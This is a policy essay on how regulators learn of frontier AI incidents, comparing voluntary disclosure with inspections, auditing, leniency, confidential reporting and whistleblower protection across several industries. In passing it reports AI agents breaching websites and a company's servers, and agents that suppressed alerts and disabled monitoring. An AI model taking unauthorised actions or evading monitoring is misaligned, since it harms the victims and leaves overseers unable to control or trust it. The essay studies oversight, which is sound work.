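| OpenAI agents had breached Australian government websites | By mid-November | Unclear |
| There had been 80 known "loss of control" incidents, including the Hugging Face attack (alleged) | 16 November | Unclear |

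Companies volunteered seven of the twelve items and outsiders found three. Nobody has shown that a legal duty to report or a subpoena produced any of them. Dividing the facts differently might change the totals, but it would still be hard to attribute items to either of those legal mechanisms.

There are two possible exceptions. The discussion-site post *OpenAI Agents Hijacked German Website* (lamplighter, 2026) repeats a social media user's claim that OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU about the German website. If this unconfirmed claim is true, officials may have learned of the incident through a legally required report, even though the public learned of it from Reuters. Bonta's figure of 80 could come from documents that OpenAI handed over under subpoena, or from adding up what companies had already published.

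The tally supports the narrow conclusion that neither compulsory reporting nor compulsory investigation was the public's main source on these incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence about what officials knew, since they keep much of what they receive confidential. Bonta's subpoena was also less than seven weeks old when he sued. The lawsuit may still bring out internal documents, as earlier lawsuits did with the tobacco companies' research.

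The tally also omits incidents that nobody disclosed or found, so if any remain hidden, the true share that companies volunteer is lower than seven in twelve. The evidence also covers only incidents. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI would volunteer a test result showing that a model could help build a weapon, or how often it discloses that customers have misused its products.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

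Supporters of disclosure can point out that OpenAI named its own models one day after tracing the attack, although American AI law did not require it to. Hugging Face had not identified the model, and an investigator starting from its logs would have been very unlikely to do so by 21 July. OpenAI also reported the flaws in the server software to its maker and contacted the owners of other affected services. Its account probably made it easier for competitors to admit to similar problems.

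Hugging Face had already announced the attack, informed the police and hired forensic specialists, so it is only partly true that OpenAI spoke first. By 20 July OpenAI had good reason to think somebody might trace the agents, and a company in that position gains by confessing early. The economic models of self-reporting would predict the announcement even from a company that cared only about money.

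Critics can say that OpenAI chose what to disclose and when. The German website is their best evidence, because it lets them compare how OpenAI handled two incidents. Hugging Face, a technology company, had detailed records and complained publicly, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of establishing it. In the German case, OpenAI reportedly stayed quiet for weeks and confirmed the incident only when journalists had the story. The comparison is rough, because taking over an obscure wiki does much less harm than breaking into a company's servers. OpenAI may have thought the German incident too minor to announce.

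The late-May warnings fit the critics' account less well. OpenAI published them even though they were embarrassing and visible mainly to its own staff. By then, journalists, lawmakers and other AI executives were pressing the company to explain itself, and it had promised a full report. That pressure may have partly substituted for an investigation, but it arose only because the public already knew about the Hugging Face incident.

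On balance, the case suggests that OpenAI disclosed incidents fastest when others were likely to find out about them, as the reporting condition predicts. A law that relied on the same motive would produce prompt reports of incidents with victims who were likely to complain publicly, and little information about the rest. However, one company's conduct over a few months is thin evidence for a general rule, and a few cases of developers volunteering incidents that no outsider could have found would weaken the case for it.

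### Will the next developer say less?

Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it. According to Boone, Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers may well respond by advising their companies to publish less.

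Bonta sued OpenAI for allegedly lacking safeguards and making deceptive promises, not for disclosing too much. He also complains that its "lack of transparency" hides the true extent of the violations. A developer that disclosed nothing and was later found out could face the same claims, plus a claim of concealment.

When disclosure can lead to a lawsuit, a developer's incentive to disclose an incident depends on how likely it is to be discovered anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawsuit costs the developer $100 million whenever an incident becomes public. If the chance of discovery is 90%, the developer will report the incident so long as hiding it and getting caught would cost at least $111 million. If the chance is only 10%, getting caught would have to cost at least $1 billion. Suing companies that disclose therefore does little to discourage announcements like the one about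 Hugging Face, but much more to discourage disclosure of an escape that stays on the developer's own servers.

OpenAI's behaviour so far is mildly reassuring. After Bonta opened his inquiry, the company published both of the documents he cited, so the inquiry alone did not stop it from publishing. The lawsuit is too recent to know its effect. A company could also publish as often as before but more vaguely, for instance if lawyers ran the internal review and released only a summary, and a count of disclosures would miss that.

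The Federal Trade Commission's approach may discourage disclosure less than California's. The commission is questioning several developers at once, including some that had said much less than OpenAI by July, so a company could not have stayed out of the inquiry just by keeping quiet. If the commission finds that a silent developer had similar incidents and acts against it, the next company will have less reason to think that OpenAI made a mistake by disclosing its own.

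## Evidence from inspections and self-reporting in other industries

The OpenAI incidents cover one company over a few months, whereas other industries have decades of experience with inspections and self-reporting. In a few cases, the firms to be inspected were chosen by lottery. The table compares these industries with frontier AI on the features most likely to affect whether their lessons apply to it.

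| Setting | Number of firms or sites | Who can see the harm | Speed of change | What officials measure | Whether the danger can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Five to ten American developers | Victims see incidents; only staff see test results | Months | No agreed standard for most dangers | A developer can switch off its own service but can't recall copied weights |
| American workplaces | 8 million | Injured workers and their employers | Slow | Detailed safety rules | Most hazards are easy to repair |
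| Gujarat's factories | About 20,000 | Anyone with the right instruments | Slow | Legal limits for each pollutant | A factory can stop further pollution |
| Nuclear programmes | Fewer than 200 states | Almost nobody, if the site is secret | Years | Quantities of nuclear material | Usually, before a state has a bomb |
| Diesel cars | A few dozen manufacturers | Anyone who measures the exhaust on the road | Years | A legal limit for each pollutant | Manufacturers can repair cars or buy them back |
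| Robotaxis | A handful | Bystanders, police and passengers | Weeks or months | Mainly crash reports | A regulator can ground a fleet in a day |

### Random inspections of workplaces

Agencies usually inspect a firm after an accident or a complaint, which makes the inspection's effect hard to measure. Inspected firms look more dangerous than others because agencies chose them for their problems. Their records would often improve even without an inspection, because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one.

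California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which removes both problems. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

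A much larger federal study at first gave a weaker result. Between 2001 and 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to decide which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect, and the study covered 13,251 of them. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries in that year and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of those workplaces, and where they did, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost roughly $4,250. But if inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, and the foundation did not consider the evidence strong.

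The final paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), was more favourable. It put the reduction at 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection over five years, which lowers the cost of preventing one to about $1,400. The 4% figure may have been lower partly because it did not correct for later inspections in the comparison group. OSHA went on to inspect 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes inspections look less useful than they are. The final paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better.

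There are too few frontier developers to repeat this experiment with them. Suppose ten developers have two serious incidents a year each, and inspectors visit five of the ten. A 9% reduction would prevent about one incident a year, while chance alone would typically move the total for those five firms by about three. A regulator could instead randomly select which training runs and test environments to inspect within each developer, which would give it many more cases to compare.

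The effect may also depend on what inspectors look for. An OSHA inspector who sees that a guardrail is missing can cite the rule this breaks, and the employer can install a guardrail that week. AI developers can have weaknesses of this kind, such as an alert that nobody followed up or a test environment with a route to the internet. Inspections might well reduce those weaknesses, but nobody has written comparable rules for hazardous capabilities.

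### Confessions under the environmental audit policy

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy has offered lower fines to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* describes the policy as partly a response to states that had gone further. Several states let companies keep documents from their own environmental audits out of court, and others proposed immunity for companies that reported their own violations.

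When a company reports its own violation, the EPA reduces only the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. It can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. If a factory saved $200,000 by not buying a filter and would owe another $300,000 for the seriousness of the violation, reporting the violation could spare it at most the $300,000.

One statistical analysis of the Audit Policy found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use it, although the economic models predict that companies confess when they fear detection. Large companies used the policy more than small ones, and companies used it more for breaches of reporting rules than for illegal emissions. Companies that disclose minor breaches, such as late forms, may do so without much fear of detection.

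*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted their attention to other facilities, and the improvement suggests that they were right to. An earlier version of the paper, a working paper with the same title (Toffel and Short, 2008), found strong evidence that abnormal releases of toxic pollution fell at facilities with clean records, but no evidence that they fell at facilities with poor records.

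*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. None of these studies could randomly assign which companies self-reported violations, so some of the companies that did may have been improving anyway.

A company that reports its own violation at least puts itself at some disadvantage. The 2008 paper cites a review which found that companies in voluntary environmental programmes did no better than companies outside them, and suggests that joining demands too little of a company to be informative. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 have the same weakness, so a developer that reports its own failure gives a regulator better evidence of good faith than one that signs a pledge.

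Rewarding that developer with fewer inspections would still be risky. The evidence for reducing inspections is strongest for facilities with good records, and AI developers have had little time to build a record. Even a developer that handled its last model responsibly may have a new one with dangers its staff have never encountered, whereas a chemical plant's equipment changes little from year to year.

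### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although measuring pollution properly at a textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently took no measurements. The researchers had independent engineers repeat the readings and found that 29% of the original readings had falsely shown a factory to be within the legal limit. Auditors tended to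 report figures just below the limit, perhaps because a spotless result would have looked suspicious.

The researchers then tried a different system at about half of 473 factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

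False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better people. The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests those payments mattered.

The factories' average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all of the fall coming from the dirtiest plants. Part of this estimate is due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest factories responded most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which include closing a plant or cutting off its electricity,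 for the worst offenders.

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat once did with industrial plants. Illinois could copy Gujarat's remedy by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a fund. Large developers will already be paying a share of the agency's costs, and some of that money could go into the fund. An unpaid evaluator, such as METR at Anthropic, has no fees to protect but can still lose its access.

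The repeat visits would be harder to copy for AI. Two honest engineers who sample the same waste pipe ten days apart should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit for each pollutant. AI evaluators could honestly disagree by a wide margin about how much a model helps someone build a weapon, so a disagreement between two of them would be weak evidence that either had lied. Random assignment is also less useful when there are few qualified evaluators, whereas 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat in the first year.

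### Publicising violations

In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It didn't announce the rule publicly, so employers could not aim to stay below the cutoff. An employer fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, so a sharp difference in what happens around them afterwards likely comes from the press release.

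Johnson (2017), in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, describes a poultry plant in Georgia that OSHA fined $73,275 for faults such as missing guardrails. The local newspaper ran the story on the day of OSHA's press release, where other employers in the area and their workers could read it.

After such a release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. By comparison, Johnson cites estimates that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by between 28% and 48%. The releases also led to fewer serious accidents nearby, so employers were doing more than preparing for inspections.

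Johnson (2020), the published version of *Regulation by Shaming*, estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 draft's estimate was "at least 40". The estimate depends on how many neighbouring workplaces one counts. In slides for a talk on the paper, Johnson (2022) included those up to 50 kilometres away and found that they improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. The direction of the effect seems much more certain than the number of inspections that one press release can match.

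A press release can't replace 210 inspections in an industry with ten firms. In AI, it would be useful mainly for reaching the other nine firms quickly. They would hardly need a local newspaper to hear about it, though they might still ignore it. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research, stresses that employers improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand changes. AI researchers rarely have unions, but their skills are scarce, so threatening to leave might have a similar effect.

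The regulator would also need to choose carefully what to publicise. Ding's model suggests that publishing what a developer's AI can do might give competitors a reason to accelerate, whereas reporting that the developer ignored its alarms gives them little reason to do so. OSHA could write its press releases only because its inspectors had already been inside. Publicity of this kind extends the effect of investigations, but it is little evidence of whether firms would have volunteered the same facts.

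### The sites Iraq did not declare

In all of these studies the authorities knew which sites existed, but nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 did not. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About twice a year, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check that the uranium fuel Iraq had declared was still there, and in November 1990 it still was. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

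After the Gulf War the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and a defector and foreign intelligence agencies helped them decide where to look. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme less than two weeks later. Inspectors did not learn until 1995, after a senior official defected, that Iraq had begun a crash programme in August 1990 to build a bomb from the declared fuel they had been counting.

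The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections of undeclared places, but it had not done so in Iraq, and it would have needed some idea of which place to name. Its governing board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to make such places easier to find. A state that accepts the protocol must declare far more, including its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment parts and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors can visit many more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium. In 2003 they found enriched uranium this way at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had refurbished before letting them take samples.

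The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. More than 140 countries have it in force.

The Iraqi case is the closest parallel to AI when the danger is a hazardous capability. An official who tests only the models that a developer submits is in the position of the inspectors at Tuwaitha, who competently counted the fuel that Iraq had declared. An AI equivalent of the Additional Protocol would require developers to declare large computing sites and every major training run, including those for internal models, and would give officials the right to visit places that developers had left out. The reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required some of these declarations but would not have allowed the visits.

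Inspectors would have fewer physical clues with AI. A data centre is too large to hide and uses a lot of electricity, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Deleted model weights leave no physical trace. The developer may keep records of the chips it used and for how long, and a regulator would probably want to require those records.

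AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors, because a training run may take months, while an enrichment plant takes years to build. The IAEA knows roughly how many kilograms of material a bomb requires, but the computing thresholds in AI laws are a much cruder guide to danger. Inspectors in Iraq could destroy the equipment they found, but if a developer or a thief has copied a model's weights, inspectors can't be sure they have destroyed every copy.

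### Volkswagen on the road

American regulators inspected Volkswagen's rigged cars and passed them. In official tests, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised this schedule and turned up the pollution controls.

Outsiders found the problem almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European officials that diesel cars built to American standards were clean on the road. It commissioned West Virginia University to drive three of them with measuring equipment on board. The results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit, so the standard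 was achievable.

Volkswagen blamed its diesel cars' excess emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update at the end of 2014, but California's air regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests, but only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. It later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty and accepted a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

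Officials' power to withhold approval for Volkswagen's cars therefore gave the company a reason to cheat and, eventually, a reason to confess. Both incentives follow from the earlier calculation about a costly delay.

Outsiders can already test a released AI model as the researchers tested the cars, by using it in ordinary conditions and comparing the results with the developer's claims. Terms of service can forbid such testing, an obstacle that car buyers don't face, so a regulator could help by protecting people who test models. If the developer doesn't release a model, only officials with access to the company's records could make the comparison.

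The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker on measurement. The West Virginia team had a legal limit in grams per mile, and nobody could explain away a result 35 times higher by arguing about what the test meant. An outsider who found that a model behaved worse in use than in testing would have no such limit to compare it with. The developer could also have updated the model in the meantime, whereas Volkswagen's cars stayed the same and researchers could retest them.

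### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it.

Cruise knew by the morning after the collision, when its staff met officials, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, described the collision but omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials,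 that a poor internet connection had interfered with some showings, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging, the most important fact.

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Suspended its driverless passenger service the same day, and settled for $112,500 in 2024 |
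| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Opened a safety investigation in October 2023, and obtained a $1.5 million penalty and stricter reporting in September 2024 |
| US Justice Department | Charged Cruise with filing a false report, and agreed in November 2024 to defer prosecution in return for a $500,000 fine |

Cruise's financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, all in 2024, after most of the damage to the company had been done. Regulators took three weeks to suspend its permits, which stopped its driverless business in California. Cruise soon halted its driverless cars across the country and recalled the software in all 950 of them, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, although it gave cost and competition as its reasons.

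Cruise reported on time, and much of what it wrote was accurate, but it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Officials discovered the omission because several agencies had received an account of the event and two of them compared what they had been told. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass AI incident reports to other agencies, which allows the same kind of check but makes the reports less secret. The office could also ask developers for the raw logs along with the written description, since the logs would include such details unless someone edited them.

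California's AI law gives no agency the power to suspend a model, though suspension was the penalty that hurt Cruise most. Suspension works for a robotaxi fleet, which is harmless once parked, and it would work for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. It would not stop people from using weights that the developer had already published.

The crash also happened on a city street, with firefighters at the scene and the car's cameras running. But if a developer omits one alarming result from an otherwise accurate report on its internal tests, a second agency will have nothing to compare the report with.

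## Leniency, confidential reporting and whistleblowers

If a developer leaves an alarming test result out of its report, the staff who ran the test still know about it. A government can try to learn what they know without sending in inspectors, by making it safer to speak or riskier to stay silent. It can reduce penalties for companies that confess, accept reports in confidence, or bar employers from punishing staff who go to the authorities. These measures usually mean giving up part of a punishment or the public's chance to find out.

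An engineer at a large Californian developer might find that an unreleased model can plan and carry out an attack on a regional power grid. The engineer's managers might think the test was unrealistic and class the result as below the company's reporting threshold. They may be right. They would have broken no obvious rule, and the model would have harmed nobody. Which of these methods would bring the disagreement to someone outside the company?

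### Discounts for exporters who confess

A company that thinks it has broken US export controls on dual-use goods can send a voluntary self-disclosure to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces them. Under the bureau's *Part 764*, disclosure counts in the company's favour, and a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation counts against it. The company gets credit only if the bureau receives the disclosure before any federal agency has learned much the same information from another source and begun an inquiry.

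The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) set the current discount for voluntary disclosure. Unless the case is egregious, the starting penalty is at most half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed the violation, and at most the full value if it didn't. Before September 2024, the limits were $125,000 and $250,000, which the bureau considered too low to deter violations. For a company that disclosed an illegal sale worth $100 million, the highest starting penalty therefore rose from $125,000 to $50 million.

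By the reporting condition, halving the penalty persuades a company to disclose only if it thinks it has at least an even chance of getting caught. If the fine for not disclosing rose to the legal maximum, which for large sales is twice the transaction's value, a one-in-four chance would be enough. Even a one-in-four chance is a lot to expect of an agency that had about 150 enforcement agents for the whole country in January 2024. Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee that the bureau's resources were "spread thin" and that its financial penalties were too small to deter violators.

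Most companies that disclose pay no fine. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that nearly all disclosures have ended with a warning letter or no action. The table shows four exceptions, all involving Russia or restricted Chinese companies.

| Company | Value of the disclosed transactions | Commerce penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | $72 million | $36.2 million | 50% |
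| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |

Exyte could have faced a penalty of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), so disclosing its violations probably reduced what it paid. But a company can't know before it discloses whether it will pay 3%, 54% or nothing. Troutman Pepper Locke expects more companies to handle violations privately if the government becomes harsher towards those that disclose.

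The Justice Department handles criminal cases separately, and disclosing only to the Commerce Department generally earns no credit with prosecutors. Under the Justice Department's March 2026 policy, it will not prosecute a company that discloses voluntarily to the right part of the department, cooperates fully and repairs the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*). Under the earlier policy for export cases, Baker McKenzie explains, such a company could expect a non-prosecution agreement, which is less favorable than a decision not to prosecute. A company that cooperates and makes repairs but narrowly misses the other conditions can still get 50% to 75% off its penalty, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate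 Enforcement Policy*.

The policy protects companies but not individuals. The Department of Justice (2026) told Bosch in its letter closing the case that the decision did not protect any individual, and that prosecutors might reopen the investigation if new information changed their view. A manager who approved an illegal sale may therefore face prison if the company confesses, and may also help decide whether it does.

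It is hard to tell how much these incentives have achieved. In a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), its enforcement chief reported nearly 500 disclosures in each of the fiscal years 2022 and 2023, with almost 80% more potentially serious ones in the second year. But the bureau's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reported that significant disclosures rose by nearly 30% from the twelve months before the policy changes to the twelve months after. The size of the increase evidently depends on the dates compared and on what officials count as serious. The United States also imposed broad new controls on Russia and on advanced chips in 2022, so companies had many more rules that they could violate.

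None of this would help the engineer. Finding a dangerous capability is not an export violation, so there would be nothing to confess. Even if there were, a disclosure counts only if the firm's senior management knew of it and authorised it. An AI regulator could still adopt the penalty for deliberate silence. It could also adopt the bureau's response to "self-blinding", the enforcement chief's term for avoiding an internal investigation so that there is nothing to disclose. The bureau considers the quality of a company's compliance programme when it sets a fine, so a company that avoids investigating can face a larger one.

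### Why cartels confess

Companies that fix prices together have a stronger reason to confess than a company that breaks the law alone, because any of them can betray the others. In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first member of a cartel to come forward before an investigation began, so that it could catch the rest. The immunity extends to employees who admit their part and cooperate, but customers can still sue the company for damages.

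A cartel member can face a much higher expected fine for staying silent than a firm acting alone, because another member may confess first. If the authority has a 2% chance of finding the cartel and the fine is $50 million, silence costs each member $1 million on average. If a member believes there is also a 30% chance that another will confess first, its chance of punishment rises to about 31%, and the average cost of silence rises to nearly $16 million. In laboratory experiments, economists found that when leniency was available, distrust between members made a high fine deter cartels even if the authority had no chance of detecting them by itself.

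Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so researchers infer the effect of leniency from the cartels that are discovered. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) built a model which predicts that, if a leniency programme works, discoveries should jump at first because detection improves, then fall because stronger deterrence leaves fewer cartels to find. Miller tested this against every indictment and information report (a type of criminal charge) that the US authorities issued in cartel cases over 20 years, and the pattern was consistent with both effects.

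That is reasonable evidence, though any other change in American enforcement around 1993 could have contributed. The evidence from Europe is weaker. The economist Steffen Brenner found no sign that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion harder, but most of the data came from before the programme's important revision in 2002.

A developer with a worrying test result usually has no accomplice who might report it first, though one of its own engineers might. Leniency for the first party to report would suit a secret agreement between several developers to hide a danger, but there is no public evidence of one. Export officials have tried to recruit competitors as informers by promising that a company whose tip leads to enforcement will get credit in any future case against it. A rival AI company would rarely know about another developer's internal test, but an employee who had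 just moved from that developer might.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects and spreads warnings about aviation hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA, which can't punish anyone, runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes telephone the person who sent it, remove the names and return a dated slip as proof of filing. They put many of the anonymous reports in a public database and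 alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard.

The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people. If it learns of the same mistake in another way, it will waive the fine or suspension as long as the mistake was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. It can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or conduct that suggests someone is not competent to fly, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

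The FAA thus gives up punishing some honest mistakes. It also gets a poor measure of how common each mistake is, since people choose whether to report. More reports about one runway may mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that pilots have started talking about it.

A similar system might have been useful at OpenAI in May 2026, when a team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity but did not understand its wider importance. A staff member could have described this near miss to a neutral analyst without first deciding whether it was an "incident", and the analyst might have seen something like it from another company. The developer would also have less to lose by reporting, because the analyst would have no power to delay a release.

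A regulator's promise to waive fines helps pilots, who fear the regulator, but it wouldn't stop a company from dismissing the engineer with the power-grid result. Removing names would also hide the engineer less well than it hides a pilot. Thousands of crews fly similar routes every day, but perhaps only one developer has a model that can attack a power grid, and a dozen people may know about the test.

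### From finder to defender

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a channel designed for hazardous capabilities in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). They based it loosely on the way security researchers report software flaws, telling those who can repair a flaw before they tell the public. It would work in four steps:

1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers that a model can do something dangerous.
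2. The finder sends the evidence to a coordinator, an office in the federal government. For some finders this would be compulsory.
3. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to defenders, mainly working groups of government agencies. Each group has a lead agency, so that somebody clearly owns the problem.
4. The defenders study the danger and prepare for it, with as much time as possible before the information becomes public.

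If the finder reported that a model could break into power stations, the energy agencies could ask the developer to let them use it to search for weaknesses and repair them. Under this arrangement, the official with the water-plant report, who had nobody to send it to, would have a colleague ready to receive it. Secrecy also keeps rivals from learning of the report, and in Ding's model this makes a leading laboratory more willing to report.

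When reports are confidential, the public cannot see whether anyone acted on them. Security researchers often address this by setting a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. A deadline is harder to justify for an AI capability. Publishing a flaw does little harm once engineers have patched it, but no patch covers every power station that a capable model could attack.

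The engineer's report might never reach the second step. The managers have decided the finding is too minor for a compulsory report, and many experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague to prove such a judgment wrong. The engineer could try the voluntary route, but would be acting without the company's permission and would need legal protection.

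By December 2026 Congress had not created the coordinator. The proposal had also relied on the reporting duty President Biden had imposed, which was no longer in force. Anthropic's early sharing of Mythos Preview had some of the same effect, but Anthropic was both finder and coordinator, and it chose the defenders itself.

### What an employee adds to the chance of detection

Whistleblower laws are meant to change the decision of one person inside the company. They can still have a large effect on the company, because several people usually know about a test and any one of them can reveal it.

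If 20 people know about a hidden result and each, without protection, has a 0.2% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 4%. If protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the combined chance rises to 33%. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of discovery and a $50 million penalty meant that a developer would report an internal test result only if reporting cost less than $500,000. With 20 protected employees, that limit rises to about $17 million. The public pays for a secure inbox, a few people to read it and some court time, which is far cheaper than stationing inspectors in every company.

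These figures are invented, and they assume that employees decide independently. In practice, 20 colleagues may all stay silent because each expects someone else to speak. An official also has to believe the report and check it, so the true probability of detection would be lower. The company can respond by telling fewer people. If only five know, the chance that one reports falls to about 10%. That would harm safety as well as enforcement, because the staff who no longer hear about a danger may include those who could have fixed it.

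The table compares the protections that exist or that Congress has considered.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | Senate bill S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a professional link to the company, including contractors | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
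| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over the matter | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish | Authorities such as Congress and the Justice Department, or their employer |
| What they can win if punished | A court order and legal fees | Remedies under national whistleblower laws | Their job back and double back pay |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Legal protection since August 2026 | Not law |

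SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the employee monthly updates and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly. The engineer would probably start there, because it brings the disagreement to people above the managers at little personal risk. The directors would then find it hard to claim they had not heard of the result.

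If the directors agreed with the managers, the engineer would have to consider going to the attorney general, and SB 53's narrow wording might leave them unprotected. An engineer who trains models and came across the result by chance may not be "responsible" for assessing such risks, in which case the law would not protect them. An engineer on the safety team would still need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The risk of a power-grid attack could meet that test, but the risk of thousands of small frauds probably would not.

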